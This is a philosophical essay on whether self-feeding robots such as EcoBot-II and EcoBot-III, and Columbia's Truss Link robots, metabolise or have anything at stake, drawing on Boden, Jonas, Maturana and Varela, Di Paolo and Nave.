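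When EcoBot-II's fuel cells weakened, it moved less often, whether or not its controller registered the change and whatever anyone called it. Part of Froese and Ziemke's criticism therefore does not apply to real depletion, because the shortage exists without an observer to interpret it.

A robot's behaviour can change as its energy runs low whether or not anyone interprets the energy level, but this doesn't show that running out is bad for the robot. A torch also dims as its battery runs down, and nobody thinks the dimming is bad for the torch. Froese and Ziemke would say much the same of a robot, which they think is still the same system after it has run out of energy.

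The Skövde simulations fall between these cases. A low level in the simulated fuel cells limited what the robot could do, so the level was more than a label. But the food, water and bacteria were numbers in a program, and the computer had the same mains supply whether or not the simulated robot starved.

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether anything matters to a robot. Suppose two robots look alike, but one is powered by fuel cells and the other by a hidden cable. Software in the second robot calculates how much power fuel cells would have produced, limits the motors to that amount and shuts them down when the simulated food runs out. Both robots wait, turn aside for fallen apples and finally stop at the same moment. Only the first contains anything that dies when the food is gone, namely the bacteria in its fuel cells.

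## What counts as metabolism, and whose it is

The Bristol engineers say the EcoBots have an artificial metabolism. The bacteria in the fuel cells do metabolise, but whether the robot does too depends on how strictly we define the word. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist and philosopher at the University of Sussex, distinguishes three senses of it in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), where she considers whether a program or a robot could ever be alive.

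### Needing energy, budgeting it and building with it

In the weakest sense, something metabolises if it depends on energy to exist. Creatures made only of software meet this condition. The botanist Tom Ray released strings of code onto a network of computers, where they copied themselves, competed for memory and evolved, and he considered them new forms of life. Boden (1998) points out that they cease to exist if the computers lose power. An ordinary robot fits less well, because its behaviour depends on energy but its frame is still there when the battery is flat.

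A stronger sense of metabolism adds an energy budget. Each individual has its own limited supply of energy, uses it for what it does, and dies when it can get no more. Boden cites Walter's tortoises, which she describes as breaking off every so often to recharge. They probably never managed to recharge, but the Beast did, so it is a better example. EcoBot-II also had a budget, since each move used about 0.06 J from its capacitors. Somebody else can provide the supply, so even a clockwork mouse seems to qualify.

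Many programs only simulate an energy budget. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, small furry animals called norns had a virtual biochemistry of 255 chemicals, including simulated glucose, toxins and antibodies. Boden objects that the game contains no actual glucose. Like the simulated robots from Skövde, a norn has no real energy supply that could run out.

Biologists normally use "metabolism" to include how an organism builds and repairs its body, which an energy budget takes as given. The organism uses matter and energy to make new molecules and to move around, and it needs a constant supply of energy because its structures tend to break down. It stores any surplus and gets rid of waste. It also converts energy into a common form, such as the molecule ATP, that many different processes in a cell can use.

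| | Depends on energy | Has its own energy budget | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norn | Yes, to exist | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| The Beast | Yes, to act | Yes, in a battery it recharged itself | No |
| EcoBot-II | Yes, to act | Yes, in capacitors | No, apart from the bacteria |
| A bacterium | Yes, to exist | Yes | Yes |

Boden concludes that robots do not metabolise in the biologist's sense and therefore are not alive. She even says that they "do not have bodies", because she thinks a body is what a metabolism makes and maintains. She also holds that artificial limbs are not strictly alive, because the user's metabolism did not make them, though people may control an artificial hand at will and come to feel that it belongs to them.

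Boden argues that life needs metabolism. Someone could object that many biologists have added evolution to the list of what makes something alive, so perhaps metabolism can be removed from it. Boden answers that evolution has a claim to be on the list because it explains so much, but no scientific discovery gives a reason to remove metabolism, and biochemistry has only made it look more important.

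Her case against non-biochemical machines is less secure. In the 1999 article she says that the biologist's sense of metabolism excludes them, but in the 1998 version she excludes robots only "as currently envisaged" and accepts that one with an exotic biochemistry, perhaps not even based on carbon, might be alive. She requires chemistry because a living thing has to make its components, resist decay, store energy and remove waste. A sufficiently elaborate machine shop could in principle do all of this with metal. Her argument is therefore strong against a robot that doesn't make its own parts, but weak against one that makes them out of steel. In *Alien life*, Boden (2003) later equated metabolism with "biochemical fine-tuning", which excludes the steel robot by definition.

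### What passes through and what stays

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted organisms with engines. Petrol enters an engine, burns and leaves as exhaust, but the cylinders and pistons were there before any petrol passed through them. A 1.4-tonne car that uses seven litres per 100 km burns its own weight in petrol about every 27,000 km, and none of it becomes part of the car.

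Food also passes through an animal, but some of it stays and becomes part of the animal's body. The gut that digests today's meal was built from earlier meals. Because an organism makes its parts from the matter it takes in, it is not a finished machine that fuel passes through.

This affects what makes an organism the same individual over time. A ten-year-old dog is the same dog it was as a puppy, though much of its matter has been replaced. Di Paolo writes in *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, a review of the book, that organisms "never actually coincide with their material constitution". They last by keeping their organisation while their matter is replaced. Jonas also argues that this makes an organism a centre of concern, but the contrast with engines can be judged separately from that claim.

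Replacing matter can't be the whole difference, though. A whirlpool in a bath keeps its shape while water runs through it, and some parts of an organism are never renewed, such as the proteins at the centre of the human eye's lens, which date from before birth. The lens is different from the whirlpool because the body made it, whereas the whirlpool didn't make the bath or the plughole that shape it.

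By this standard, EcoBot-II was an engine. It took in flies and released carbon dioxide, but its chassis stayed as the engineers had built it. It also took in little matter for its size. The robot weighed 780 grams and ran for eleven days on about 0.16 grams of fresh fly. At that rate, it would have needed nearly 150 years to eat its own weight, which a mouse does in about a week.

### Self-production in two clauses

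The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea of a self-building system more exact with their definition of autopoiesis, or self-production. They define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. In the wording that Boden quotes, these components have to do two things, which come to this in plainer terms:

1. *Production:* by interacting, they continuously regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
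2. *Boundary:* they make the system a distinct unit in space by determining where the network ends.

A cell's enzymes help make more enzymes and the fatty molecules that form its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. If it tears and they drift away, the reactions stop, and without those reactions the cell can't renew its membrane.

Milan Zeleny showed in a 1977 computer model how such a boundary can form. Particles move around a grid according to about twenty rules. A catalyst turns two particles of raw material into a link, and the links join into a chain that eventually closes around the catalyst to form a membrane. Raw material can still get in, but the catalyst and any loose links can't get out. If part of the membrane falls apart, its remaining links can bond again and close the gap. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered the model alive,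 because they held that a living system has to produce itself in physical space.

Maturana and Varela also exclude a set of chemical reactions that sustain one another in a test tube, because the glass sets the reactions' boundary. The same reasoning excludes the EcoBots. Each bacterium makes its own membrane, but the walls of the fuel cell, the sheet between its two compartments and the robot's chassis were all made in a workshop.

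The definition is stricter than Boden's account of metabolism in two ways. She allows that a frozen spore might stop metabolising altogether without being dead, if it could start again. For Maturana and Varela, a living system that stops producing itself has died. They also treat autopoiesis as all or nothing. Boden's account leaves more room for partial cases, which makes it easier to apply to robots.

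### The bacteria and the robot

The bacteria in an EcoBot metabolise in the biologist's sense, because they use their food to make membranes, enzymes and more bacteria. Ieropoulos and colleagues note that the electrode taps only a small portion of the bacteria's energy. Nothing the bacteria make becomes a wheel, motor or circuit, but they do maintain a little of the robot. Where they form a film on the anode, that film is a working part of the fuel cell and renews itself. The fuel cell's reactions also help keep the cathode moist.

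Critics of robotics use the term *tin-can robots* for machines whose components, as *From Maps to Metabolism* explains, are all produced and organised by an engineer rather than by the machine's own self-maintaining activity. An EcoBot would still be a tin-can robot, even though it has something alive inside it.

The Bristol engineers reply that the robot and its microbes should count as partners. They call this arrangement artificial symbiosis, and Ieropoulos and Melhuish (2018), in *Energy and metabolism*, name such robots "SymBots". The machine stops if the microbes stop producing energy, but the machine also brings the microbes food and removes their waste. The metabolism would then belong to the partnership as a whole.

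EcoBot-II did not fit this description, because people, not the robot, gave its bacteria food and water. EcoBot-III fits much better. For seven days, its pumps used electricity from the bacteria to feed them and remove their waste.

Even so, two things can keep each other going without sharing a metabolism. If a pacemaker drew its power from the heartbeat it controlled, each would depend on the other, but nobody would say that the pacemaker metabolised.

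The engineers could point out that animals depend on former bacteria too. Mitochondria, which make most of the ATP in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, yet nobody concludes that only the mitochondria metabolise. But a cell uses ATP to build itself, including most of each mitochondrion. Human mitochondria have genes for only 13 proteins and get the rest from the surrounding cell. EcoBot-III, by contrast, used its electricity to run pumps and motors, and no part of the machine grew or healed.

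Gut bacteria are a closer comparison, because they remain separate organisms. In a cow's stomach, microbes ferment grass that the cow could not digest alone. The cow then digests many of the microbes, which provide much of its protein, so their matter ends up in its muscles. People depend less on their gut bacteria, and mice in a sterile laboratory can live without any and still build their own tissue from food. The bacteria add to a metabolism that the animal already has, whereas an EcoBot without bacteria has no metabolism.

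Cases like these have led some philosophers to question how far organisms produce themselves. In *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, Reynolds and Baedke (2025) argue that research on microbes challenges several of enactivism's core concepts, including self-production, autonomy and operational closure (the idea that the processes that make up an organism depend on one another in a closed loop). They think the research points instead to symbiosis and dependence on others, and that enactivists should moderate their commitment to autopoietic theory.

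If they are right, the Bristol engineers can answer the objection that an EcoBot depends on another organism. That dependence can't by itself disqualify the robot, since a cow depends on other organisms too. But a cow and its microbes together make nearly everything in the cow, while neither the robot nor its bacteria make the EcoBot's wheels. Treating the robot and bacteria as a single system doesn't remove this difficulty, because that system still doesn't make most of its own parts.

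### Robots that take parts from other robots

Engineers at Columbia University have studied how a robot could get its own parts, which the EcoBots cannot do (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Robot Metabolism*, uses the term "robot metabolism" for any process by which a robot grows under two conditions. The robot must do the physical work itself, helped only by robots built from the same components, and it may receive nothing from outside except energy, and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

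Their building block, the Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar with two motors that push out its ends, extending it from 28 cm to 43 cm. Each end holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so links attract each other at almost any angle. Pulling two connectors apart takes about 13.7 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.4 kg. A link lets go by pulling its end all the way in, which draws the magnet back inside its shell.

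In the main experiment, six loose links started at the top of a carpeted ramp. Three joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle then attached to the star, making a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against a weighted cardboard cylinder and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. Farther down the ramp, the tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

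Each new shape could do something that the one before it could not. The speeds in this table come from the published length and duration of each crawling step:

| Shape | Links | Speed down a 10-degree slope | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | 9.7 cm/min | Crawls forwards and backwards |
| Triangle | 3 | 2.3 cm/min | Steers around obstacles |
| Diamond with tail | 6 | No figure | Crosses a 2.5 cm threshold |
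| Tetrahedron | 6 | 10.9 cm/min | Topples itself over a 2.5 cm bar |
| Tetrahedron with stick | 7 | 18.2 cm/min | Moves faster |

The last row gives the headline result, a 66.5 percent gain in speed over the plain tetrahedron. With the stick, the robot covered about a quarter less ground per step, but each step took 16 seconds instead of 36. It was also the least steady of the shapes and tended to turn sideways. Growth sometimes made robots slower, as a triangle moved at only a quarter of the speed of a single link. All these figures are for travel downhill, and Wyder and colleagues left out stretches where a robot got stuck.

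They also tested two kinds of repair. In one, robots crawled off a 30 cm ledge so that the fall would break their magnetic connections. The triangle often survived the fall intact. A triangle, a star and a diamond with a tail each came apart and regained their shape, but several other attempts failed, sometimes with links rolling away down the ramp. The falls damaged no links, so the robots were reassembling working parts.

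The other test came closer to replacing worn tissue. Truss Links have a program that makes them contract and let go when their battery runs low, which the team compares to programmed cell death. A tetrahedron with a stick first attached itself to a spare link. The team then triggered this program in the old stick, which dropped off and rolled away. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare about three minutes after the start, and eventually walked off with it. If it replaced its other six links the same way, it would keep its form while all its matter changed, much as Jonas says an organism does.

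Tetrahedra could also help make other tetrahedra. One stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot with its stick and lifted a flat arrangement of links by one corner, so that the loose ends could join underneath. This method took 61 trials to develop, and after the last change to the setup it worked in three of ten attempts.

### What people and factories supplied

A person at a keyboard controlled the links in every physical experiment, either directly or by starting a scripted movement. A laptop did most of the computing and sent commands over Wi-Fi. The links had almost no sensors, so they could not have found a spare part by themselves. None of this breaks the team's two conditions, which cover physical help and materials but not who decides what the robot does.

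People also had to shape the ramp. Folding the diamond into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts. During those attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, and the operator learned the controls. After the team stopped adjusting the ramp, the first success came on the sixth try.

To find out how much of this could happen by chance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which six links moved at random for 20 minutes. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of the runs, partly because the links started close together, but no tetrahedron appeared. The team still concludes that links could "grow" by acting randomly, given enough time. They may be right, but it could take a very long time. If the chance of a tetrahedron forming were even 0.15 percent per run, there would be about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in 2,000 runs. At that rate, links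 moving at random would take more than nine days on average to form one, much longer than their batteries could last.

People made the links too. Each contains over $200 in materials, including factory-made motors, a microcontroller, magnets and two lithium batteries. The connectors and motor shafts sometimes loosen with use. A robot can't tighten them, though it could discard the whole link if it found another.

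Hod Lipson, who leads the laboratory, compares the modules to amino acids, which living things take from one another and reuse. Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* quotes him calling the field a form of "machine metabolism". The comparison fits the reuse of standard parts, but an animal that eats protein breaks it down into amino acids and builds its own proteins from them. A Truss Link arrives with its motors, battery and computer already working, so taking one in is more like receiving an organ transplant than eating.

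The source of the supply also matters. Animals can live by eating one another because plants keep making new living matter out of air, water and light. Truss Links have no equivalent of plants. Without a factory, a robot could take links from another robot, but the total number of working links would only fall. Wyder and colleagues acknowledge this in saying that their robot ecologies could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material".

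### Combining food and spare parts

EcoBot-III turned food into electricity but could not replace any of its solid parts. The Truss Link robots could replace parts, but people charged their batteries. A single machine might digest food for power and use that power to swap worn modules for new ones.

Today's fuel cells would make this extremely slow. The two batteries in a Truss Link hold about 10 kJ. At EcoBot-III's full output of 207 J a day, charging one link would take 49 days, even if nothing else used the power. A tetrahedron with a stick has seven links, which would take 11 months to charge.

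If better fuel cells solved this problem, the machine would gather its own energy and use some of it to maintain its body, which is part of what Boden requires. But it still wouldn't build that body. Its food would become electricity and waste, while its modules would arrive finished from somewhere else. A living cell can use the same food for energy and for building itself. It can burn a molecule of glucose or use the carbon to make part of a membrane, and it also makes the enzymes that do this work.

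The combined machine would fail Maturana and Varela's definition for a similar reason. It might satisfy the boundary clause fairly well, because its links would hold it together as a distinct object. But it would fail the production clause, because the links would only move and join other links, not produce them.

Some newer robots do form material in place. *Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment* (2026) describes a robot with a network of vessels, in which new functional material forms inside the body in response to its surroundings, giving the robot hardware it was not built with. The study contrasts this with self-healing materials, which only restore what was there before, and with root-like robots that grow by binding soil at their tips. Making a new part inside the body is closer to the biologist's sense of metabolism than plugging in a module. To fully meet that sense,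 the robot would also have to make the vessels and whatever else the process depends on.

To meet the full requirement, a robot would need something like an onboard factory that could turn raw material into struts, motors, circuits and the factory's own tools. It could perhaps get there gradually, first printing its own plastic struts while still relying on people for motors and chips. On Boden's account, such a robot might count as partway to a metabolism, but Maturana and Varela would say it was not autopoietic at all. A machine that combined EcoBot-III with Truss Links would not have taken even this first step, because it would make none of its own solid parts.

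## Precariousness: what is lost when the energy runs out

A cell's enzymes and membrane break down unless the cell keeps replacing them, whereas a robot's struts and motors can lie in a cupboard for a year and barely change. Enactivists call the cell's condition precariousness. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, call a system precarious if the processes that make it up would tend to run down or stop when each is isolated from the rest of the system's organisation, in otherwise identical physical conditions.

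Precariousness differs from fragility, from wear, and from merely needing power. A wine glass breaks easily, but it can stand on a shelf for centuries without doing anything to stay whole. A motor's bearings wear out because the motor turns, so rest preserves them, whereas a cell that stops all its activity usually falls apart. A desk lamp needs electricity to shine, but switching it off doesn't damage the lamp.

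### A glider in the Game of Life

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use "fragility" more broadly and distinguish three kinds, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Their example is a glider, a small moving pattern in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules, which every cell follows at every step:

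- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

A glider has five live cells, marked # here:

```
start        one step later
. # . .      . . . .
. . # .      # . # .
# # # .      . # # .
. . . .      . # . .
```

At each step, two of the glider's live cells die and two new ones appear. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further along the diagonal. The glider lasts only because it keeps re-forming, which makes it a useful toy model of an organism.

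Systemic fragility concerns the whole pattern. If someone deletes the middle cell of the glider's bottom row at the start, two live cells remain after one step and none after two. The glider is gone, but the grid and rules are unchanged. In *Deriving the intrinsic viability constraint of an emergent individual from first principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) use a glider's organisation to work out which surroundings it can survive.

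Processual fragility concerns the events inside the pattern. In the glider's first step, a cell below the bottom row comes to life because it has three live neighbours. Without the middle one, it would have only two and would stay dead. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, draws the glider as a network of such events, in which the result of one helps cause others at the next step.

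Thermodynamic fragility concerns what the parts are made of. An enzyme breaks down by itself, and a biological cell needs energy and raw material to make another. The Game of Life can imitate some of this, since a live cell with no live neighbours dies at once and an empty region stays empty. But nothing in the game has to maintain the grid or supply energy for the next step.

Beer and Di Paolo relate each kind of fragility to what a system's definition takes for granted. Anything hardwired from the outset is safe, and anything that emerges from the system's activity can disintegrate without upkeep. Their model is a pattern on a grid, so applying the distinction to robots means extending it. For a physical machine, the three kinds might become these questions:

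| Question | Docking robot | EcoBot-III | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic: can the whole come apart? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processual: do its processes stop without one another? | Some do, since driving and charging each depend on the other | Yes, since the pumps feed the bacteria that power them | Yes |
| Thermodynamic: do its parts decay unless its own activity renews them? | Hardly at all | Only the bacteria | Yes, nearly all of them |

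Almost any machine meets the first condition, and a robot that recharges itself partly meets the second. Robots and cells differ most on the third.

### Stopping the energy and restoring it

One way to test how much of a system depends on its own activity to exist is to cut off its energy, wait, restore the energy and see what has been lost. Some parts would have decayed anyway, so it helps to compare the system with an imagined twin that kept running in the same conditions. This test is not part of Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition of precariousness, and the verdicts on particular robots below apply the idea rather than report findings from their work.

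When the battery in one of Kernbach's Jasmine microrobots falls below 3.05 volts, the robot stops until somebody recharges it, and then it carries on as before. If it lay idle for ten years, its plastics would age, but an identical robot that had driven around for those years would probably be in worse condition.

The battery is a partial exception. A lithium battery left flat for months may never hold a proper charge again, so a robot that recharges on time preserves one of its own parts. A map in the robot's working memory is another partial exception. The charge in ordinary memory chips leaks away, so circuits have to rewrite it many times a second. If the robot uses the map to find its charger, the map helps to preserve itself. When the power fails, the map disappears, but the chip that held it is undamaged, and the robot can make another map by exploring again.

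The Mars rover Spirit lost more than that. It needed power from its solar panels to run its heaters, and when NASA stopped trying to contact it in 2011, engineers thought the cold had probably damaged its electronics. Its activity had been protecting its body. But the danger came from the Martian winter, and a rover switched off in a warm room would have kept for years, whereas a cell decays even at its ideal temperature.

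If EcoBot-II went unfed for long enough, so many of its bacteria would starve that fresh flies could not restart it. Its wheels, motors, capacitors and electrodes would still be usable, and somebody could get the same machine running again by filling the fuel cells with new sludge and giving the bacteria time to settle. EcoBot-III comes closer to being precarious, because its own pumps delivered the bacteria's food. If the pumps stopped, the bacteria would starve. The robot's activity therefore keeps one of its parts alive, but the rest of the robot would last just as well without that activity.

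An animal cell without energy soon loses control of what crosses its membrane. Salts leak in, water follows, and the cell swells. Its own enzymes begin to digest it. Restoring glucose and oxygen after that doesn't help, because the structures that would have used them are gone. Brain cells can reach this point within minutes, while some bacteria survive starvation for months.

### Seeds and dried tardigrades

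Some organisms do stop and restart. Tardigrades are animals less than a millimetre long, and many species can dry out almost completely. Their metabolism falls too low to detect, but if someone adds water years later, they may start walking within hours. A date palm seed about 2,000 years old has germinated. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2026) includes dormant organisms among the cases that make it hard to say exactly when a living thing has died.

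A system that can restart may still be precarious. Otherwise, a dried tardigrade would count as non-precarious, like the docking robot. Drying removes the animal's energy supply, but also the water in which most of its decay would take place. Di Paolo and Iizuka's comparison requires the physical conditions to stay the same, and drying changes them. A tardigrade that stays wet and gets no food will die. Similarly, if someone paused the Game of Life for a year, the glider would still be intact, but only because the pause had stopped its decay along with its activity.

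The animal also has to get itself into the dry state. It contracts its body, and some species make molecules that protect their cells. Many animals die if they dry too fast. Drying doesn't stop decay completely, so damage to the DNA builds up until the animal cannot revive.

The dried tardigrade is awkward for an enactivist. Its activity is not what holds it together while it is dry, so it is hardly precarious then. On Maturana and Varela's strict view, a living system that stops producing itself has died, so adding water would bring a dead animal back to life. It seems better to say that the animal is precarious during its active life and that dormancy suspends this. But since a dormant animal can restart, organisms differ from robots in what happens when the energy stops and ordinary decay continues, not in an inability to restart.

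### A candle flame

A candle flame fails the restart test more quickly than any of these robots. If a jar smothers the flame, lifting the jar lets air back in but does not relight it. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes how the theorist Mark Bickhard uses the flame as an example of a process that maintains itself. Its heat vaporises the wax it burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen and carries away waste. This keeps the flame hot enough to continue burning.

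Synthetic Zero's *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016), a talk abstract, gives hurricanes and sand dunes as other examples of precariousness and treats life as an extreme one. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reviews Nathaniel Virgo's argument that simple chemical patterns, which last only while energy or matter flows through them, share many properties with organisms.

Few people think that going out is bad for a flame. So either precariousness is not enough to give something stakes, or a flame has very faint stakes. The first answer is more plausible, but enactivists must then explain what the flame lacks. A flame does not make its own wick or wax. It also does nothing about a coming shortage, since it burns much the same near the end of its candle as it did before.

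The Beast searched for a socket when its battery ran low, but its body would have survived if it had found none. The flame stops existing when its fuel runs out, and it cannot search for more. Combining the two seems to require a robot that forages and whose body would fall apart if it found no food.

### A robot rigged to destroy itself

An engineer could easily build a robot that is destroyed when its battery runs out. Suppose a docking robot carries a capsule of acid above its circuits, and an electromagnet holds back a spring that would break the capsule. When the battery runs flat, the magnet releases the spring and the acid destroys the electronics, so the robot cannot restart. Each time this robot reaches its charger, it prevents its own destruction.

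The robot might count as precarious on a loose reading of Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition, because its processes would end for good if it didn't recharge. An enactivist would say that this is the wrong kind of danger, and McShaffrey and colleagues, writing about computer models of cells, offer a way to explain why. The programmer of such a model usually decides what counts as death. Some tumour models, for example, treat tissue as dead when its oxygen falls below a chosen level. McShaffrey and colleagues call such limits extrinsic. A self-maintaining system has to satisfy an intrinsic limit to stay intact, so a theorist would have to derive that limit from the system's organisation.

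Their distinction concerns models, but the acid robot seems to have a physical version of an extrinsic limit. The engineer could set the spring to release at 2.9 volts instead of 3.05, or remove the capsule, and the robot would work just as well. Recharging only keeps the spring from moving and does not repair or replace anything that was decaying.

Even a deliberately designed danger can be inseparable from the organism it threatens. To stop engineered bacteria from surviving outside the laboratory, biologists have redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* so that the bacteria die unless people supply an artificial amino acid. This dependence is as deliberate as the acid capsule, but the amino acid goes into proteins that the bacterium needs and has to keep making, so nobody can simply remove the danger and leave the rest of the bacterium as it was.

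Cells also contain machinery for destroying themselves. In apoptosis, a damaged or unwanted cell cuts up its own proteins and breaks into small packages. A starved cell would still decay in other ways if that machinery were blocked, whereas the rigged robot would last if its acid were removed. This difference is a better reason for rejecting the rigged robot than the fact that somebody planned its destruction.

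### Kathryn Nave on unstable bodies

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that living bodies are unstable in a way that machines are not. She makes this argument in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), and her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025). One view she criticizes is that living amounts to keeping certain variables steady.

Her main example is the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. It monitors millions of sensors and calls on reserve power when demand rises. It also runs on electricity, so a bad enough failure would shut the centre itself down once its backup generators ran out. The centre therefore depends on its own success in a weak sense. But its transistors and copper wires do not disintegrate when the current stops, and it can continue as before when the power returns.

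Nave writes that a cell's existence also depends on its activity, because its membrane and enzymes need constant rebuilding. She cites estimates that proteins in a non-dividing mammalian cell last around two days, and that a slime mould can replace its whole outer membrane in 4 to 10 minutes. A human body replaces about 0.2 percent of its cell mass each day.

The parts of an organism are unstable, and they also help to rebuild one another. Instability alone would not be enough. Uranium decays, Nave points out, but its decay does not power anything that makes more uranium. She draws on the theorists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, who call this mutual rebuilding "closure of constraints". A constraint here is a structure that directs a flow of energy or matter, as an enzyme or a pipe does. In an organism, the flows rebuild the structures that direct them.

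Nave also uses this to criticise other enactivists. She thinks defining autonomy as a closed network of precarious processes includes too many systems, because processes can depend on one another while running through structures that need no upkeep. For example, the docking robot's map helps it find power, and the power preserves the map, but both depend on a chip that neither made.

By her standard, EcoBot-III would fall well short, because none of its electricity went into making a pump or a tube. Kernbach's robots and the acid robot would fail for the same reason. A flame would do a little better, since its heat creates the air current that feeds it, but it uses up the candle that holds it in place.

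### Whether engineers could build it

One reply to Nave is that precariousness comes in degrees. Organisms contain both durable and unstable parts. The heartwood of an oak is dead and can stand for centuries, and tooth enamel lasts after the animal dies. Robots contain a few perishable parts among many durable ones. If natural systems fall on a scale of precariousness from sand dunes through flames to cells, robots could move along it too.

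Nave could answer that the proportion of perishable parts does not matter, because the oak made its own heartwood and its living tissue still has to rebuild itself. That is a good answer to someone who only counts durable parts, but it does not show that an engineer could never build a machine organised in the same way.

Engineers have already made soft robots out of gelatine, which rots. But a gelatine robot that does nothing about the rot is not precarious in the enactivist sense. Many self-healing plastics close a cut without any help from the robot, so the robot's activity is not what keeps them whole.

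A more promising design would combine the two in a robot whose tubing breaks down within ten days unless a pump keeps supplying it with fresh material. The pump would run on energy from food that arrives through the same tubing. If the robot starved, the pump would stop, the tubing would leak, and any later food could not reach the fuel cells. Starvation would cause this damage without an added bomb. One part of the robot would be precarious in all three of Beer and Di Paolo's senses, although people would still have made the pump.

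Extending this to the whole body would take far more power than microbial fuel cells supply. If the 6 kg EcoBot-III replaced 0.2 percent of its mass each day, as a human body does with its cells, it would need 12 grams of new material. Ordinary plastic takes roughly 80 kJ per gram to produce, counting the oil that goes into it, so 12 grams would take about 960 kJ. That is more than 4,600 times the robot's full output of 207 J a day. Ready-made ingredients would reduce the energy needed, but people would have to supply those too.

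Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open the possibility of artificial autonomy, but they say a designer would have to create conditions in which a system could form and sustain itself, rather than specify the finished system. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) describes a software version of this, in which a body has to emerge and hold together under simulated physical rules, without researchers defining it in advance. The dangers to such a body come from its own organisation, so it avoids the acid robot's problem. But like the glider, it exists in a world that a computer maintains without the body doing any work.

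Di Paolo and Iizuka also suggest that an artificial system might be autonomous without producing its whole body. Patterns of behaviour could sustain one another at a higher level, even on durable hardware. This is their main disagreement with Nave about robots. If precarious behaviour is enough, a robot might need only habits that would die out unless it kept acting on them. Nave's view would also require the machinery that carries out those habits to be at risk.

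## Stakes: the enactivist argument, premise by premise

A candle flame is precarious, but few people would say that going out is bad for it. Enactivists therefore need more than precariousness to explain why starving matters to an animal and not to a robot. They find the rest in the work of Hans Jonas, Di Paolo, and Froese and Ziemke. None of these writers sets the argument out as a list, but applied to robots that feed themselves it has five premises:

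1. A system has stakes only if events are good or bad for it by a norm of its own.
2. It has such a norm only if its existence depends on its own activity.
3. That activity must produce the system itself, not only power its operation.
4. The system must also register threats to its existence and counter them.
5. Today's self-feeding robots fail premise 3 and meet premise 4 only weakly.

If all five premises are true, these robots have nothing at stake when their food runs out. But the first four give only necessary conditions for having something at stake, so they don't show that a system meeting them all would have it. Froese and Ziemke state that their own requirements for an agent with a perspective on the world are necessary but not sufficient, and they expect to add more. Concluding that a bacterium has something at stake, or that some future robot would, takes a further step.

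### A norm of the system's own

Many machines can do well or badly by some standard. The theorists Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot on a tabletop that must keep moving without falling off the edge, and they would call it cognitive for as long as it uses its sensors to do so. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. The robot breaks this rule when it crosses the middle, but that makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the experimenter who set the rule.

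Di Paolo makes a related point about Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg invented as thought experiments. In one, the light sensor on each side drives the wheel on the other. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp. Di Paolo argues that light has no meaning for the vehicle, even though it looks as if the vehicle wants it. With microphones in place of the light sensors, the same vehicle would approach a loudspeaker. EcoBot-II steered in a similar way, and its fuel cells got nothing from the lamp it approached.

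One objection to premise 1 is that a norm can be real without belonging to the system in this sense. A heart that quivers instead of pumping is failing at something, whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan explain this by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Design can similarly give artefacts functions. EcoBot-III's pump was designed to move liquid, so when it broke, it failed at its function.

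These norms are real enough, but meeting them can be bad for the thing that has them. Knowing what something is for therefore doesn't settle whether anything is good for it. When a honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting does what natural selection shaped it to do, but it usually tears out and the bee dies. Similarly, a torpedo does what its designers wanted when it blows itself up.

A defender of functions could answer that an animal's drive to stay alive also comes from natural selection, so it is no more the animal's own than a robot's goals are. That seems right about the drive's origin, but premise 1 requires a norm by which the system itself can gain or lose, and an inherited norm could be one. By the same reasoning, a robot might have a norm of its own even if someone designed it to have one.

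### Having to keep going

In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, used homing torpedoes as an example of purposeful behaviour. Such a torpedo detects a ship, steers towards it and corrects its course when the ship turns. Jonas thought that sensing and steering don't amount to a purpose without a centre of concern between them.

Jonas traced that concern to the way an organism exists. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest. For an organism, "to be going is its very existence", and that existence can end at any time. Froese and Ziemke call the machine's condition "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing". They conclude that current AI systems have nothing to be concerned about, because they go on existing whether or not they do anything.

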